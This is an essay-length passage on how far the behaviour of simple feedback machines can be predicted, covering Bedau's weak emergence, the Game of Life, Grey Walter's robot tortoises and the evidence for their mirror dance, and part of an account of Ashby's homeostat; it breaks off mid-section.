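# Complex behaviour from simple machines, and how far it can be predicted

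## Feedback, determinism and what it means to predict a machine

Machines with only a handful of parts can behave in complicated ways that their own builders often fail to foresee. Grey Walter's robot tortoises of 1949 are an early example. Each ran on two valves, the glass tubes that amplified signals before the transistor. Later examples come from robotics, from artificial life (the attempt to build lifelike systems in software or hardware) and, most recently, from large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In each of these fields, people want to know how much of a machine's future behaviour they can predict from its construction or from watching it run.

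Part of the difficulty is that "unpredictable" has several meanings. It may mean that nobody knows the machine's rules, that the machine involves chance, that the calculation takes too long, or merely that somebody did not expect the result. A machine can be unpredictable in one of these senses without being so in the others.

### Feedback inside a machine and through its surroundings

Feedback occurs when a system's output returns as part of its input. A textbook summary from Caltech defines it more generally as the connection of two or more systems, each changing over time, so that they influence each other.

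The thermostat is the usual example of negative feedback, in which a deviation from a set value causes a change that reduces the deviation. When the room falls below the set temperature, the thermostat turns the furnace on. Once the air has warmed, it turns the furnace off, the room cools, and the cycle starts again. The University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* lists some of the disturbances that a thermostat corrects for, such as opening doors, changes in the weather and the number of people in the room. The thermostat only has to measure the air temperature to correct for all of them.

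When a microphone stands in front of its own loudspeaker, it picks up the loudspeaker's sound, the amplifier strengthens it, and the loudspeaker puts it out again. If the returning sound is too strong, the system becomes unstable, according to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feedback*. Suppose that each trip round the loop multiplies the sound by 0.9. After fifty trips about half a per cent of it remains, and nobody notices it. If someone turns up the volume until the factor is 1.1, the sound is 117 times as strong after fifty trips, which take less than half a second if the loudspeaker is three metres away. A small change in volume has therefore changed the type of behaviour, from a sound that dies away to one that grows. The sound keeps growing until the amplifier can deliver no more power, and the audience hears a howl. This is called positive feedback, in which the loop enlarges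 a deviation until it reaches some limit.

Feedback can also make a machine easier to predict, and the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture that accompanies these notes shows how engineers use it for this purpose. Call the input to an amplifier X, its output Y and its gain (the factor by which it multiplies a signal) H. A return path takes a fraction G of the output and subtracts it from the input, so that Y = H(X − GY). Solving for the gain of the whole circuit gives Y/X = H/(1 + GH). With H at 1,000 and G at one tenth, the circuit has a gain of 9.90. If the amplifier ages and H drops by half, to 500, the circuit's gain is still 9.80. An engineer can therefore predict fairly accurately what the circuit will do while knowing very little about the component that does the amplifying. The drawback is that the feedback removes most of the original gain.

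The feedback loops of the thermostat and the microphone both run through the air of the room. The surroundings matter more for a machine that moves about, because every movement changes what it senses next. The same lecture gives the example of balancing a broom on the palm of the hand. This is practically impossible with closed eyes, since one would have to know in advance exactly how the broom will fall and what every draught will do. With open eyes, one can see how each movement of the hand changes the broom's tilt and use the new tilt to guide the next movement.

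*Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, 1999) discusses a robot of this sort, which the AI researcher Luc Steels had described a few years earlier. The robot runs two simple behaviours at once, one that steers it towards walls and another that steers it away from obstacles. It moves closer when it is too far from the wall and veers off when it is too near, so it travels along the wall. Yet no sensor registers that the robot is keeping an equal distance, and neither behaviour uses such a quantity. The wall-following comes from a feedback loop between the program and the wall, so someone who has only the program is missing half of the loop.

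### Knowing the rules and knowing what will happen

A machine is deterministic if it has exactly one next state for each present state and input. This is true of the machine whether or not anybody knows its rules, and it does not settle whether anybody can predict what the machine will do. The owner of a good watch can say where the hands will be next Tuesday at noon without having seen the gears. A physicist with a Geiger counter and a weak radioactive source knows the governing laws very well, but she cannot say when the next click will come because the decays happen by chance.

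The least intuitive case is a machine that is fully known and deterministic but still hard to forecast. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, illustrates it with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three of its neighbours were. There are no other rules, and nothing is random.

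Some patterns in this world are easy to predict. A two-by-two block of living cells never changes. A "glider", a pattern of five cells, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so after 4,000 steps it will have moved 1,000 cells. But another pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, expands irregularly and throws off debris and gliders in all directions. Some patterns grow for ever, and as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether this one does is to run the game. The R pentomino settles down after 1,103 steps.

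The French mathematician Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows the whole present state of the world and all its laws, and could therefore know the whole future. Bedau writes that such a calculator would be much faster than a human being but "would still need to simulate".

Physical machines add a difficulty that the Game of Life does not have. The definition of determinism mentions inputs, and a robot in a room receives inputs from the floor, the light and whoever walks past. Bedau points out that predicting any open system, even in principle, would require knowing beforehand every accidental influence that will reach it from outside. Chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, can make prediction harder still, but Bedau thinks that the need to simulate is common in complex systems whether or not they are chaotic.

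### Prediction in detail and prediction in kind

A prediction in kind gives the type of behaviour that will occur, or how often it will occur, while a prediction in detail specifies particular events, with their places and times. For example, anyone who puts a kettle on can predict that the water will boil within a few minutes and that bubbles will rise from the bottom, but nobody can predict where the four-hundredth bubble will form.

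In the Game of Life, we can predict how random starting fields usually behave even when we can't predict what a particular field will do. Bedau's example is the property of quickly producing a glider, which he defines as showing a glider that survives for at least twelve steps within the first hundred. He shows two random starting fields, one with a glider forming by step 26 and another that had produced none by step 115. He holds that, in general, nobody could have told them apart without running them. But most random fields do produce gliders quickly, and an observer can run many of them, measure the proportion that do, and state it as a statistical law.

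Bedau's other example goes further, because the researchers predicted the kind of behaviour they would see and then tested the prediction. The physicist Norman Packard had written a simulation in which a population of agents looks for food, reproduces and mutates. Earlier runs with a fixed mutation rate had shown that the population did best at rates around or just below a transition, roughly between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Below the transition, the population kept whatever habits it had; well above it, the population lost useful habits to random mutation. The researchers then gave each agent a gene for its own mutation rate. They expected natural selection to push the rates towards the transition, and it did. When they scrambled all the agents' behavioural genes at step 333,333, so that the population had to learn afresh, the rates rose sharply and later fell again, also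 as expected.

The prediction was good, even though nobody could have named the agents that would survive. The researchers based it on earlier runs of the same model, and someone who had only read the program would have had much less information to work from.

### Weak and strong emergence

Writers on these subjects often call such behaviour "emergent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes the general notion as behaviour of the whole that depends on the parts yet has some autonomy from them. Bedau gave this vague notion an exact sense. A state of the whole system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules that govern the parts and the external conditions (the starting state and any outside input), but only by simulation. Simulation means applying the rules step by step, so the work grows roughly in proportion to how far ahead one wants to look.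 The fate of the R pentomino is weakly emergent, provided that no shortcut exists, but the glider's position after 4,000 steps is not, because a single division gives it.

That proviso is a weakness. Bedau concedes that he knows of no proof that the R pentomino's fate can be determined only by simulation, and he relies on the evidence that nobody has found another way. He does have a related proof that no single procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever stabilise. Another objection is that the definition only describes human ignorance. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* attributes a version of it to the philosopher Jessica Wilson, for whom Bedau's notion concerns what people can know and not what there is. Bedau holds that whether a shorter derivation exists is a mathematical fact, regardless of what anyone has discovered. This seems right, but it leaves users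 of the definition unsure whether it applies in most actual cases.

Strong emergence is a far more radical idea. The philosopher David Chalmers set out the contrast in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002) and again in *Strong and weak emergence* (2006). A phenomenon is strongly emergent if truths about it do not follow even in principle from truths about the lower level, so that nature would need additional fundamental laws to account for it. Chalmers believes that there is exactly one clear case, consciousness. Bedau finds the idea "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no use for it in science. The patterns in the Game of Life are certainly not strongly emergent, since they follow from the rules. (Chalmers also uses the term "weak emergence", but for whatever is unexpected given the lower-level principles, which is a looser notion than Bedau's.)

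### The surprise test

Ronald and colleagues worried that artificial life researchers were using the word "emergence" to attract attention and to avoid explaining their results, so they proposed a test for when a system deserves the label. A designer builds the system by specifying local interactions between its components in one language. An observer, who knows the design completely and may be the designer, describes the global behaviour of the running system in another language. The system passes if the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer and the behaviour therefore surprises them.

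Ronald and colleagues applied the test to a simulated wasp colony, in which each wasp places bricks according to a lookup table of the bricks around it. The colony builds nests that closely resemble natural ones, and it passes the test. Steels's wall-following robot fails because anyone who knows its two behaviours can easily work out their combined effect. Simulated birds are a more awkward case. They follow three steering rules (keep clear of neighbours, match their heading, stay near them) and form lifelike flocks that part around an obstacle and reunite. This was a clear case of emergence in 1987, but Ronald and colleagues thought one could argue that it no longer was by 1999, because computer graphics had made the technique familiar.

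The simulated birds had not changed in those twelve years. Surprise depends on the observer and fades with learning. According to slides from the systems engineers' society INCOSE, it comes the first time but hardly the second. Ronald and colleagues knew this and proposed considering how hard the observer has to work to close the gap between the two descriptions, a point that Ronald and Sipper (2001) repeated when they turned to robots. This helps with trivial surprises, such as a conjuror's tricks, but whether a behaviour counts as emergent still depends on the observer. Chalmers accepted this in a note from his student days and called emergence a psychological property. Bedau later set the surprise test aside as subjective in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*.

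His own definition avoids this problem. Everyone who has read about the R pentomino knows that it stops growing and need not be surprised by it again, but the only known derivation still takes 1,103 steps. The definition also separates two complaints that builders of machines tend to confuse. One is that they did not foresee a behaviour, as when a builder overlooks something and so fails to foresee wall-following. The other is that they could not have foreseen it without running the machine.

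The surprise test is still useful in practice, especially in a variant that the original paper mentions in passing, in which the experimenter writes down her expectations before the system runs. Surprise then becomes a failed prediction on record, which other people can check. It shows what one informed person failed to foresee, without requiring a proof that no shortcut exists.

### Capability and observed behaviour

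A system may be capable of much more than an observer has seen it do. Its capabilities are what it can do under some attainable conditions, while an observed behaviour is what it did on one occasion, under the conditions at the time. In the Game of Life, for example, somebody who had only ever seen the two-by-two block would conclude that the rule produces nothing at all. But with a very particular starting pattern, the same rule can produce a universal computer, a machine that can carry out any algorithm. Bedau recounts how Conway showed that streams of gliders, and patterns that destroy gliders, can be arranged to act as logic gates, and that the gates can be assembled into such a computer.

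An observer therefore learns much more from seeing a robot do something than from seeing it not do it. A robot that follows a wall once has shown that it can, at least in that room and from that starting point, whereas one that does not may have had no wall nearby to follow. But a single success can also mislead. A robot that wanders at random will sometimes reach a lamp, and a visitor who sees this may conclude that it can find lamps. To check, the visitor would have to move the lamp and watch again, preferably many times.

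## Grey Walter's robot tortoises

William Grey Walter (1910–1977) was a physiologist who studied the electrical activity of the brain at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol. Between Easter 1948 and Christmas 1949, according to the University of the West of England's *The Grey Walter Online Archive*, he built two small wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. He worked on them at home with his wife Vivian, also a brain researcher. Boden's *Grey Walter’s Anticipatory Tortoises* reports that the couple used war-surplus parts and pieces of old alarm clocks, and that most scientists dismissed the machines as toys for nearly thirty years, partly because of the excited newspaper coverage.

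Walter published few technical details, so his readers could hardly work out how the circuit produced each behaviour. The roboticist Owen Holland filled much of this gap in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), using documents from the institute's archives. The most useful is a set of operating notes that Walter wrote around 1960 for somebody about to demonstrate a tortoise.

### Few parts, many connections

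Walter wanted to know what makes a brain capable of so much. He put the number of cells in the brain at ten billion, and a working model with that many parts would have been far too large and expensive. He therefore asked whether the brain's elaborate functions depend less on the number of its cells than on the richness of the connections between them. If so, even two or three connected parts should behave in interesting ways, and his laboratory could easily build a machine that small.

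Walter calculated that the number of ways to connect 1,000 elements has about 300,000 digits. This is right if each element either does or does not send a signal to each of the 999 others, which gives 999,000 yes-or-no choices. He supposed that each pattern of connections could produce a different behaviour. He allowed that many millions of these might be lethal or useless, but excluding them makes no real difference to a number of this size. The supposition is more doubtful, because a great many patterns may produce the same behaviour.

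With only two elements, A and B, Walter could list all the possibilities. Suppose A produces behaviour a and B produces behaviour b.

| Inside the machine | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Neither element is active | None |
| A is active | a |
| B is active | b |
| Both are active, independently | a and b mixed together |
| A drives B | b, depending on A |
| B drives A | a, depending on B |
| A and B drive each other | a and b in alternation |

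Walter thought that an observer could identify the first four cases simply by watching. To identify the last three, in which one element drives another, the observer would have to interfere with the machine. For example, somebody who sees only behaviour b cannot tell whether B is working alone or A is driving it. Disconnecting A settles the matter, because b will stop if A was driving it. (Strictly, this means that watching cannot confirm that B is working alone either.)

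### Two valves, two relays and two motors

A tortoise has three wheels. One motor drives the front wheel, and another steers it by turning it about a vertical axis, always in the same direction and through full circles. The two rear wheels have no motor. A photocell sits on top of the steering column, so it always faces the way the front wheel is rolling. A shroud in front of the photocell admits light only from that direction.

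The shell hangs from a rubber mount and can swing a little in any direction. If the shell hits something or the tortoise tilts on a slope, the shell moves far enough to close a switch. The photocell and this switch are the machine's only sensors.

Two valves and two relays sit between the sensors and the motors. A relay is a switch that changes over when enough current flows through its coil. Each relay sends battery current to the driving motor when the relay is on and to the steering motor when it is off. Relay 2 takes its current straight from the battery, but relay 1 takes it through a small headlamp and a resistor, so it can deliver only about half as much.

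In the dark, valve 1 passes its full current, which keeps relay 1 on. Light on the photocell reduces this current. A moderate light does not reduce it enough to release relay 1, but valve 2 amplifies the change, and relay 2 switches on. Only a much brighter light can switch relay 1 off, since it has a single stage of amplification behind it. The brightness of the light therefore selects one of three states. Walter (1953), in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, an appendix to his book *The Living Brain*, gives the motor speeds for each. (*Machina speculatrix* was his mock-Latin name for the species.)

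| Condition | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Driving motor | Steering motor | Headlamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | On | Off | Half speed | Full speed | Lit |
| Moderate light | On | On | Full speed | Stopped | Out |
| Bright light | Off | On | Full speed | Half speed | Lit |
| Shell displaced | Alternates | Alternates | Half and full speed in turn | Full and half speed in turn | Lit |

The headlamp was fitted to light up whenever the steering motor runs. It goes out in moderate light because relay 2 then short-circuits it. The lamp later had effects that Walter had not intended.

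### The four patterns

Walter called the first pattern "exploration". The front wheel keeps swivelling as it rolls, so the tortoise crosses the floor in loops, much like the path of a point on the rim of a moving wheel. The photocell swivels with the wheel and scans the whole horizon. In a dark room this goes on indefinitely.

When the photocell turns to face a moderate light, relay 2 switches on, the steering motor stops and the driving motor goes to full speed. The tortoise rarely goes straight to the lamp, because the front wheel has stopped at whatever angle it had when the light reached the photocell. Unless that angle was straight ahead, the tortoise follows a curve and the photocell gradually swings off the light. Relay 2 then switches off, and the wheel makes nearly a full turn before the photocell faces the light again. By then the tortoise is pointing more nearly at the lamp, so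 the next run is straighter. After many such corrections the tortoise reaches the lamp, although nothing in the circuit registers where the lamp is.

One of the two connections between the valves runs through a capacitor, which passes changes in the signal but not a steady level, so a very faint light from a distant lamp stops the scanning for only a moment. The tortoise moves slightly closer before the wheel starts turning again, so on the next turn the light is a little stronger and the pause a little longer. Once the light is strong enough, the other connection, which also passes steady signals, holds relay 2 on for as long as the photocell faces the lamp.

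The tortoise stops approaching when the light becomes too bright. Brightness rises with the inverse square of the distance, so a lamp that just triggers relay 2 from four feet away is four times as bright from two feet. Closer still, the light switches off relay 1. The steering motor then restarts at half speed while the driving motor continues at full speed, and the tortoise swerves away. Walter wrote that the machine seeks "an optimum light, not a maximum". Like a thermostat, the tortoise uses negative feedback, approaching when the light is too weak and turning away when it is too strong.

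When an obstacle pushes the shell aside, a switch connects the output of valve 2 back to the input of valve 1. This creates positive feedback. Each valve amplifies the other's signal, as a microphone and its loudspeaker do when they howl, and the amplifier becomes an oscillator. The relays then cycle between their dark and bright-light states about once a second. Walter chose the timing so that the machine steers hard and pushes gently for about a third of each cycle, then pushes hard and steers gently for the rest. It butts, turns and recoils until the shell swings free. This is the last case in Walter's list, in which two elements drive each other and two behaviours alternate.

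While the circuit oscillates, it cannot amplify the photocell's signal, so light cannot attract the tortoise. Light still has a small effect because it shortens the cycle, so the avoidance movements are faster near a lamp than in the dark.

Walter called the obstacle pattern "prepotent" over the responses to light, and Boden compares this ranking with the layered control of later behaviour-based robots. Walter did not need to add a part to choose between the patterns, because the same two valves serve all of them and cannot do anything else while they are oscillating. The circuit supports his hypothesis to some extent, since one extra connection turns an amplifier into an oscillator and gives the machine a new type of behaviour. But much of the variety comes from the mechanical layout and from the room. If the photocell were fixed to the body, the same circuit would no longer scan the horizon.

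### A run to a lamp behind an obstacle

Suppose someone switches on a tortoise in a dark room with a lamp at the far end. Between them is a heavy box, low enough for the light to pass over it. The tortoise first loops across the floor with its headlamp lit. When its photocell swings past the lamp, the headlamp goes out, and the tortoise stops looping and moves off quickly. It soon loses the light, scans, finds it again and sets off on a better course.

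When the shell hits the box, the valves begin to oscillate. The tortoise stops responding to the lamp, which still shines on its photocell, and shuffles along the side of the box in a series of pushes and turns. If it went on responding to the lamp, it would keep pushing against the box. If it reaches a corner, the shell swings back and the switch opens. The valves go through one more oscillation before they work as amplifiers again, so the tortoise keeps manoeuvring for about a second without responding to the lamp. Walter called this delay a brief memory of the obstacle. It gives the tortoise time to get clear before the lamp can draw it back towards the box.

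Once the amplifier recovers, the tortoise approaches the lamp as before. Near the lamp, relay 1 switches off and the machine swerves away, loses the light, scans and returns, so it ends up circling the lamp. The interruption has helped it reach the lamp, even though the parts that respond to light temporarily stopped working properly. According to Walter, the oscillation adds an irregular but persistent search for a way round whenever something blocks the path.

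One of Walter's photographs seems to show a run of this kind. He fixed a candle to Elsie's back and left the camera's shutter open in a darkened room, so the flame traced the robot's path on the film. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024) describes the result as an approach, an avoidance manoeuvre during which Elsie ignored the light, and a second approach that ended in circling. Holland is more cautious, because the trace has four or five forward and backward movements at the obstacle and he cannot rule out that the light caused some of the forward ones. The trace also contains no clear evidence of the brief memory. He thinks that the target, another candle, was too dim to trigger the avoidance of bright light, and that Elsie may have circled it because she kept bumping into its support.

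### Behaviour without a part of its own

Some of the tortoises' behaviour had no component devoted to it. Walter was especially proud of how they behaved between two equal lights, a situation that recalls the puzzle of Buridan's ass, which starves between two identical bundles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. The tortoise heads for one lamp, rather than getting stuck or travelling straight between them, because its photocell faces only one direction at a time and detects one lamp before the other as it scans. If it gets too close to that lamp, it swerves away and may then go to the other.

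Walter listed "free-will in the sense of unpredictability" among the qualities he wanted in his model, and he offered the tortoise's behaviour between two lamps as an example. But he also called the system deterministic. According to the notes, which lamp the tortoise visits first depends on the exact angle of the scanner and its bearing relative to the body. Someone who knows the circuit can predict that the tortoise will visit one lamp and then the other. To predict which it will visit first, they would also have to know the angle of the front wheel when the machine was switched on.

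Walter also understood that a design change could easily remove this behaviour, which looks like choice but comes from a simple and rather clumsy way of finding a lamp. He wrote that with two photocells the tortoise would keep more closely to a beam of light and make a better self-directing missile. But it would have to start out pointing roughly in the right direction, and it would no longer explore or solve Buridan's dilemma.

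The tortoises also tidied up, according to Walter's notes. A tortoise heading for a lamp butts aside any low, lightweight objects in its way. It then swerves away from the lamp, wanders about and returns, pushing more of the objects out of the open floor with each trip. Sometimes they end up in what looks like a neat arrangement against the wall. The wall probably accounts for most of this, because it stops the objects that reach it. Walter's own account is the only evidence for the behaviour, since none of the photographs in Holland's paper shows it.

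The return to the hutch took more planning. Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a battery charger inside the hutch. A tortoise has no sensor for the state of its battery, but the amplification of its valves falls as the battery runs down, and this weakness of the circuit served as a hunger signal. When the battery is fresh, the hutch lamp is bright enough to switch off relay 1, so the tortoise swerves away from the entrance. When the battery is weak, the lamp no longer switches off the relay, and the tortoise runs up to the lamp and into the hutch. There the charger was supposed to hold the machine until the battery was full, after which the lamp would again repel it.

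That was the intended design, but Holland found no record of a tortoise ever completing the whole cycle with full success. The lamp set fire to the original hutch, and the replacement never had a charger. In a 1950 BBC newsreel, Elsie heads straight for the hutch, but Holland is almost certain that somebody had disabled the steering to get a straight path. Walter conceded in his book that most of the machines would "perish by the wayside" if left alone. Later accounts have often omitted these qualifications. *Neurorobots as a Means Toward Neuroethology and Explainable AI* (2020) and Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics* both present recharging in the hutch as fact. The photographs support a more modest claim, since two of them show Elsie entering the hutch from different sides.

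Other behaviour depended on surfaces that happened to be nearby. At a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, a tortoise amused people by repeatedly heading for women's legs. Boden supposes that their nylon stockings were reflecting the light.

### The mirror dance

The tortoises' most famous behaviour began with the headlamp, which Walter had connected to the steering circuit so that observers could see when the steering motor was running. The lamp was not meant to affect the machine's behaviour, but the tortoises responded to light, so they could respond to the lamp too.

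Suppose a tortoise exploring a dark room comes to a mirror. Its steering motor is running, so its headlamp is lit. When the photocell turns towards the mirror, the lamp's reflection reaches it and relay 2 switches on. This stops the steering, sends the driving motor to full speed and puts out the headlamp. The reflection disappears with the lamp, relay 2 switches off, and the lamp and the steering motor come on again. If the photocell has not yet turned far, the reflection reaches it and the cycle repeats. An electric bell works in a similar way. The current pulls the hammer across, which breaks the circuit, and the hammer springs back and closes it again.

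Walter wrote in *The Living Brain* that a tortoise would linger in front of a mirror, jigging "like a clumsy Narcissus". When two tortoises met face to face, each was attracted by the other's headlamp but put out its own as soon as it responded. In Walter's account, the two fell into a joint oscillation that ended in "a stately retreat". *On Artificial Life and Emergent Computation in Physical Substrates* (2020) quotes his remark that such encounters gave "an eerie expression of purposefulness, independence and spontaneity".

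Walter discussed the mirror in a 1954 talk, and *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance*, a page on the robot historian Reuben Hoggett's website, reproduces the passage. Walter said that this behaviour and the one he described next had emerged only some time after he built the machines. He called them "quite frankly, surprising to us", but said that he and his colleagues should of course have been able to predict them.

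He was probably right. He knew that the photocell responded to lamps, that the relay that responded to light also switched off the headlamp, and that mirrors reflect light. Someone who thought to ask what would happen in front of a mirror could have worked out in a few minutes that the lamp would flicker. The flickering is therefore not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, since one can derive it without simulating the machine. The builders missed it because they thought of the lamp as an output for people to look at, and did not consider that its light could reflect back to the photocell. A circuit diagram does not show this connection, because there is no wire. The exact path of the dance is much harder to predict, because it depends on the angle of approach, the speed of the relays and how far the wheel turns between flashes.

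Walter wrote that if an animal behaved like this, an observer going purely by the evidence might accept it as a sign of "some degree of self-awareness". *Accomplishments of an Artefact*, a manuscript from the institute, argues that because the dance appears always and only in this situation, one may formally treat it as diagnostic of self-recognition. It also suggests that recognising oneself may depend on perceiving one's own effect on the surroundings. Holland dates the manuscript to 1953 or later and thinks it may be Walter's.

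This suggestion has some merit, because the loop does separate the machine's own light from other lights. An ordinary lamp stays on when the tortoise responds to it, while the reflection of the headlamp goes out. But Walter also wrote that a white surface has the same effect as a mirror, which weakens the claim that only a tortoise's own image sets off the dance. The dance only requires some of the machine's light to come back. The circuit also keeps no record of the event, apart from brief charges on its capacitors, and the tortoise behaves no differently afterwards. We know how the machine works, and none of it requires self-awareness. Walter's argument is more useful as a warning about the test, because if two valves and a lamp can pass it, an animal that passes it has not shown much either.

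Walter and later writers give different explanations for the tortoise's dance in front of a mirror. Walter attributed it to the headlamp switching itself off and on. According to Boden, the tortoise touched the mirror, moved away and was then drawn back by the light. IEEE Spectrum's *Meet the Roomba's Ancestor* describes it approaching until the reflection became too bright, then retreating. These explanations involve different feedback loops, based on the headlamp, the shell switch and the avoidance of bright light, but each would make the machine move back and forth in front of a mirror.

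### What the surviving evidence supports

It is hard to decide between these explanations from the photographs, because Walter recorded the robots' paths with candles on their backs, and the robots responded to light. One photograph shows Elsie approaching a candle behind a polished fire-screen. *Accomplishments of an Artefact* mentions that the reflection of her own candle distracted her for some time. Holland infers from this that the tracing candles were bright enough to trigger an approach. Elmer and Elsie were therefore probably responding partly to each other's candles, and not just to the headlamps, in a photograph that the manuscript presents as cooperation followed by competition.

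The difficulty is most serious in the photograph of Elsie at the mirror. By far the brightest lights in it are her candle and its reflection. Unlike the headlamp, a candle does not go out when the photocell responds to it, so it cannot produce the loop that Walter described. The trace is also a regular zigzag along the mirror, while the drawing of the dance that Walter published in *Scientific American* in 1950 shows a much more irregular and complicated path. Holland thinks the photograph probably shows Elsie approaching the reflected candle, bumping into the glass, backing off and approaching again. This is close to Boden's version of the dance, and it involves no self-recognition, even in Walter's formal sense.

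Walter nevertheless seems to have used this picture as evidence. The *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* page reports that a diagram of it appears in the transcript of his 1954 talk, where he pointed out the zigzag and called it characteristic of a machine responding to its own reflection. If Holland is right, the recording equipment produced the zigzag.

Holland allows that the dance may well have happened and that this photograph is simply not a record of it. Hoggett identifies the robot in the 1950 drawing as Elmer, whose behaviour may have differed from Elsie's. The loop also works only if the reflected headlamp is bright enough to operate relay 2. A mirror one foot away makes a lamp look as if it were two feet away, and in the photograph of both robots Elmer's headlamp is too dim to see. The photocell may have detected light that the film didn't record, but the dim headlamp leaves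 some doubt about whether the loop would have worked.

Working replicas could, in principle, settle the matter. Elmer and Elsie disappeared after 1951 and were probably scrapped. That year the institute's technician, W. J. "Bunny" Warren, built six better-made tortoises, three of which were shown at the Festival of Britain. The University of Bristol's *Grey Walter and his tortoises* says that Holland found one of the six in 1995, in the London basement of Walter's son Nicolas. It was too fragile for long experiments, so Holland's group at the University of the West of England built two copies, with Warren's help and some original parts. The University of the West of England says the copies "accurately reproduce" the behaviour of the originals.

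Hoggett, however, writes that when he visited the robotics laboratory in Bristol in 2009, someone told him that they had been unable to reproduce the self-recognition behaviour satisfactorily. This account is second-hand, and Hoggett does not name the speaker or say how many attempts they made or with what mirror and lighting. The university's more favourable statement is equally general and does not mention the mirror. Even a failure in careful tests would leave some doubt about Elmer, because the copies follow Warren's 1951 design and have modern motors. The lamp, the motors and the relays would all affect whether the photocell is still facing the mirror when the headlamp comes back on.

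The evidence for the simpler behaviours is better, though the cause is not always clear from the photographs. Holland finds clear examples of exploration, with the headlamp tracing its loops, and of long runs towards a light. In another photograph, Elsie approaches a lamp and then circles it at a distance, which the manuscript presents as the search for an optimum. But she may have lost the light and started scanning again, in which case she was failing to reach the lamp, not avoiding it. In the picture of the two equal lights, Elsie goes to one candle and then the other, as Walter claimed, but Holland can see no light in the right place to attract her for the last half of the second run.

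The machines were also unreliable. The BBC newsreel shows one tortoise whose obstacle response was not working, and the University of the West of England notes that Elmer and Elsie needed frequent attention. Someone who had studied only the circuit diagram would have predicted the behaviour of a tortoise in good repair, so the prediction would sometimes have been wrong.

Walter later designed a learning circuit called CORA, which could learn to treat a whistle as a sign of light after the whistle had come shortly before the light about ten to twenty times. He described it in *Scientific American* in 1951. According to IEEE Spectrum, he ended that article by saying that machines with still more circuits and inputs were feasible but would become less stable, and that scientists would eventually find their reactions to several stimuli at once too difficult to understand.

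## Ashby's homeostat and other machines that search for their own wiring

Walter expected machines with more circuits to become less stable. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester, built a machine that used instability. Whenever it became unstable, it kept changing its own connections until it was stable again. He called it the homeostat and described it in *Electronic Engineering* in 1948. Ashby (1952) gave a fuller account in *Design for a Brain*, with recordings of the machine's behaviour, and thanked Walter for his criticism.

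Ashby wanted to explain why learning usually changes behaviour for the better. His standard example was a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may spit at it, sniff it or walk almost into it, but later it settles at a distance that is neither too hot nor too cold. No single action in the nervous system is correct in itself. An engine driver closes the throttle by bending his elbow, but if he moves to the other side of the cab, the same movement opens it. A nervous system must therefore find a combination of actions that suits the situation, and Ashby asked what sort of machine could do this without a designer choosing the combination.

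### Four magnets and a second loop

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top that swings to either side like a meter needle. The magnet carries a wire that dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so the voltage on the wire depends on the magnet's position. A valve converts this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the magnet's distance from the centre. Each unit sends its current to the other three and back to itself, and coils around each magnet turn the incoming currents into a push to one side.

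Each of these sixteen connections has two controls. One sets whether a swing to the right in one unit pushes another unit right or left, and the other sets how much of the current gets through. With some settings, the magnets come to rest at the centre and return there if pushed away. With others, each movement causes a larger one, and the magnets swing outwards faster and faster.

So far this is an ordinary feedback system that a person has to adjust by hand. Ashby then gave each unit a uniselector, a stepping switch with 25 positions, which could take over from the hand controls. Each position puts a different set of components into the circuit, and Ashby took their values from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes, and the unit's switch advances one position every two or three seconds until the magnet returns. The four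 switches together have 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations.

Ashby used chance only once, when he chose the homeostat's components. After that the machine was at least approximately deterministic, because the positions of its four magnets and four switches at one moment determined what happened next. But an observer who could see only the magnets would see them behave in one regular way and then change to another for no visible reason. Ashby thought this could reconcile the view that living things are strictly determined with the view that they change spontaneously. The first view would describe the whole system, and the second only the part the observer could see.

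### Ultrastability

Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable. Each combination of switch positions gives the magnets what he called a field, a map of how they would move from every possible starting point. An ultrastable system rejects any field that carries the magnets to the limit and keeps the first one that does not. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Multistable System* describes the mechanism as a second-order feedback that rules out any equilibrium in which the essential variables are outside their proper limits. In an animal, the essential variables would include body temperature.

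Ashby compared the homeostat with an aeroplane's autopilot. A correctly connected autopilot levels the plane whenever it rolls. If a mechanic connects the ailerons (the flaps that control rolling) the wrong way round, the autopilot makes every roll worse until the plane crashes. An ultrastable autopilot would also make the roll worse at first. But once the plane had tilted far enough, the autopilot would change its own connections until it found a set that levelled the plane.

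Two units are enough to show how this works. Let x and y be the distances of their magnets from the centre, and ignore the magnets' momentum. Suppose that they move according to

dx/dt = −x + 2y
dy/dt = −2x − y

The terms −x and −y mean that each magnet would return to the centre if left alone. The other terms are the connections. Unit 2 pushes unit 1 in the direction unit 2 has swung, and unit 1 pushes unit 2 in the direction opposite to unit 1's swing. A system of two such equations is stable if its trace is negative and its determinant is positive. The trace is the sum of the two self-terms, (−1) + (−1) = −2. The determinant is the product of the self-terms minus the product of the connections, (−1)(−1) − (2)(−2) = 5, so the system is stable. After a push of ten degrees, the magnets swing back and forth, and their combined deflection falls to half a degree within three units of time.

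Reversing the connection from unit 1 to unit 2 gives dy/dt = 2x − y. The trace is still −2, but the determinant is 1 − 4 = −3. The eigenvalues, which are the growth rates of the system's two basic patterns of movement, are 1 and −3. The pattern in which the magnets lean the same way grows, while the one in which they lean in opposite directions dies away. If unit 1 starts one degree off centre, both magnets reach 45 degrees after about 4.5 units of time.

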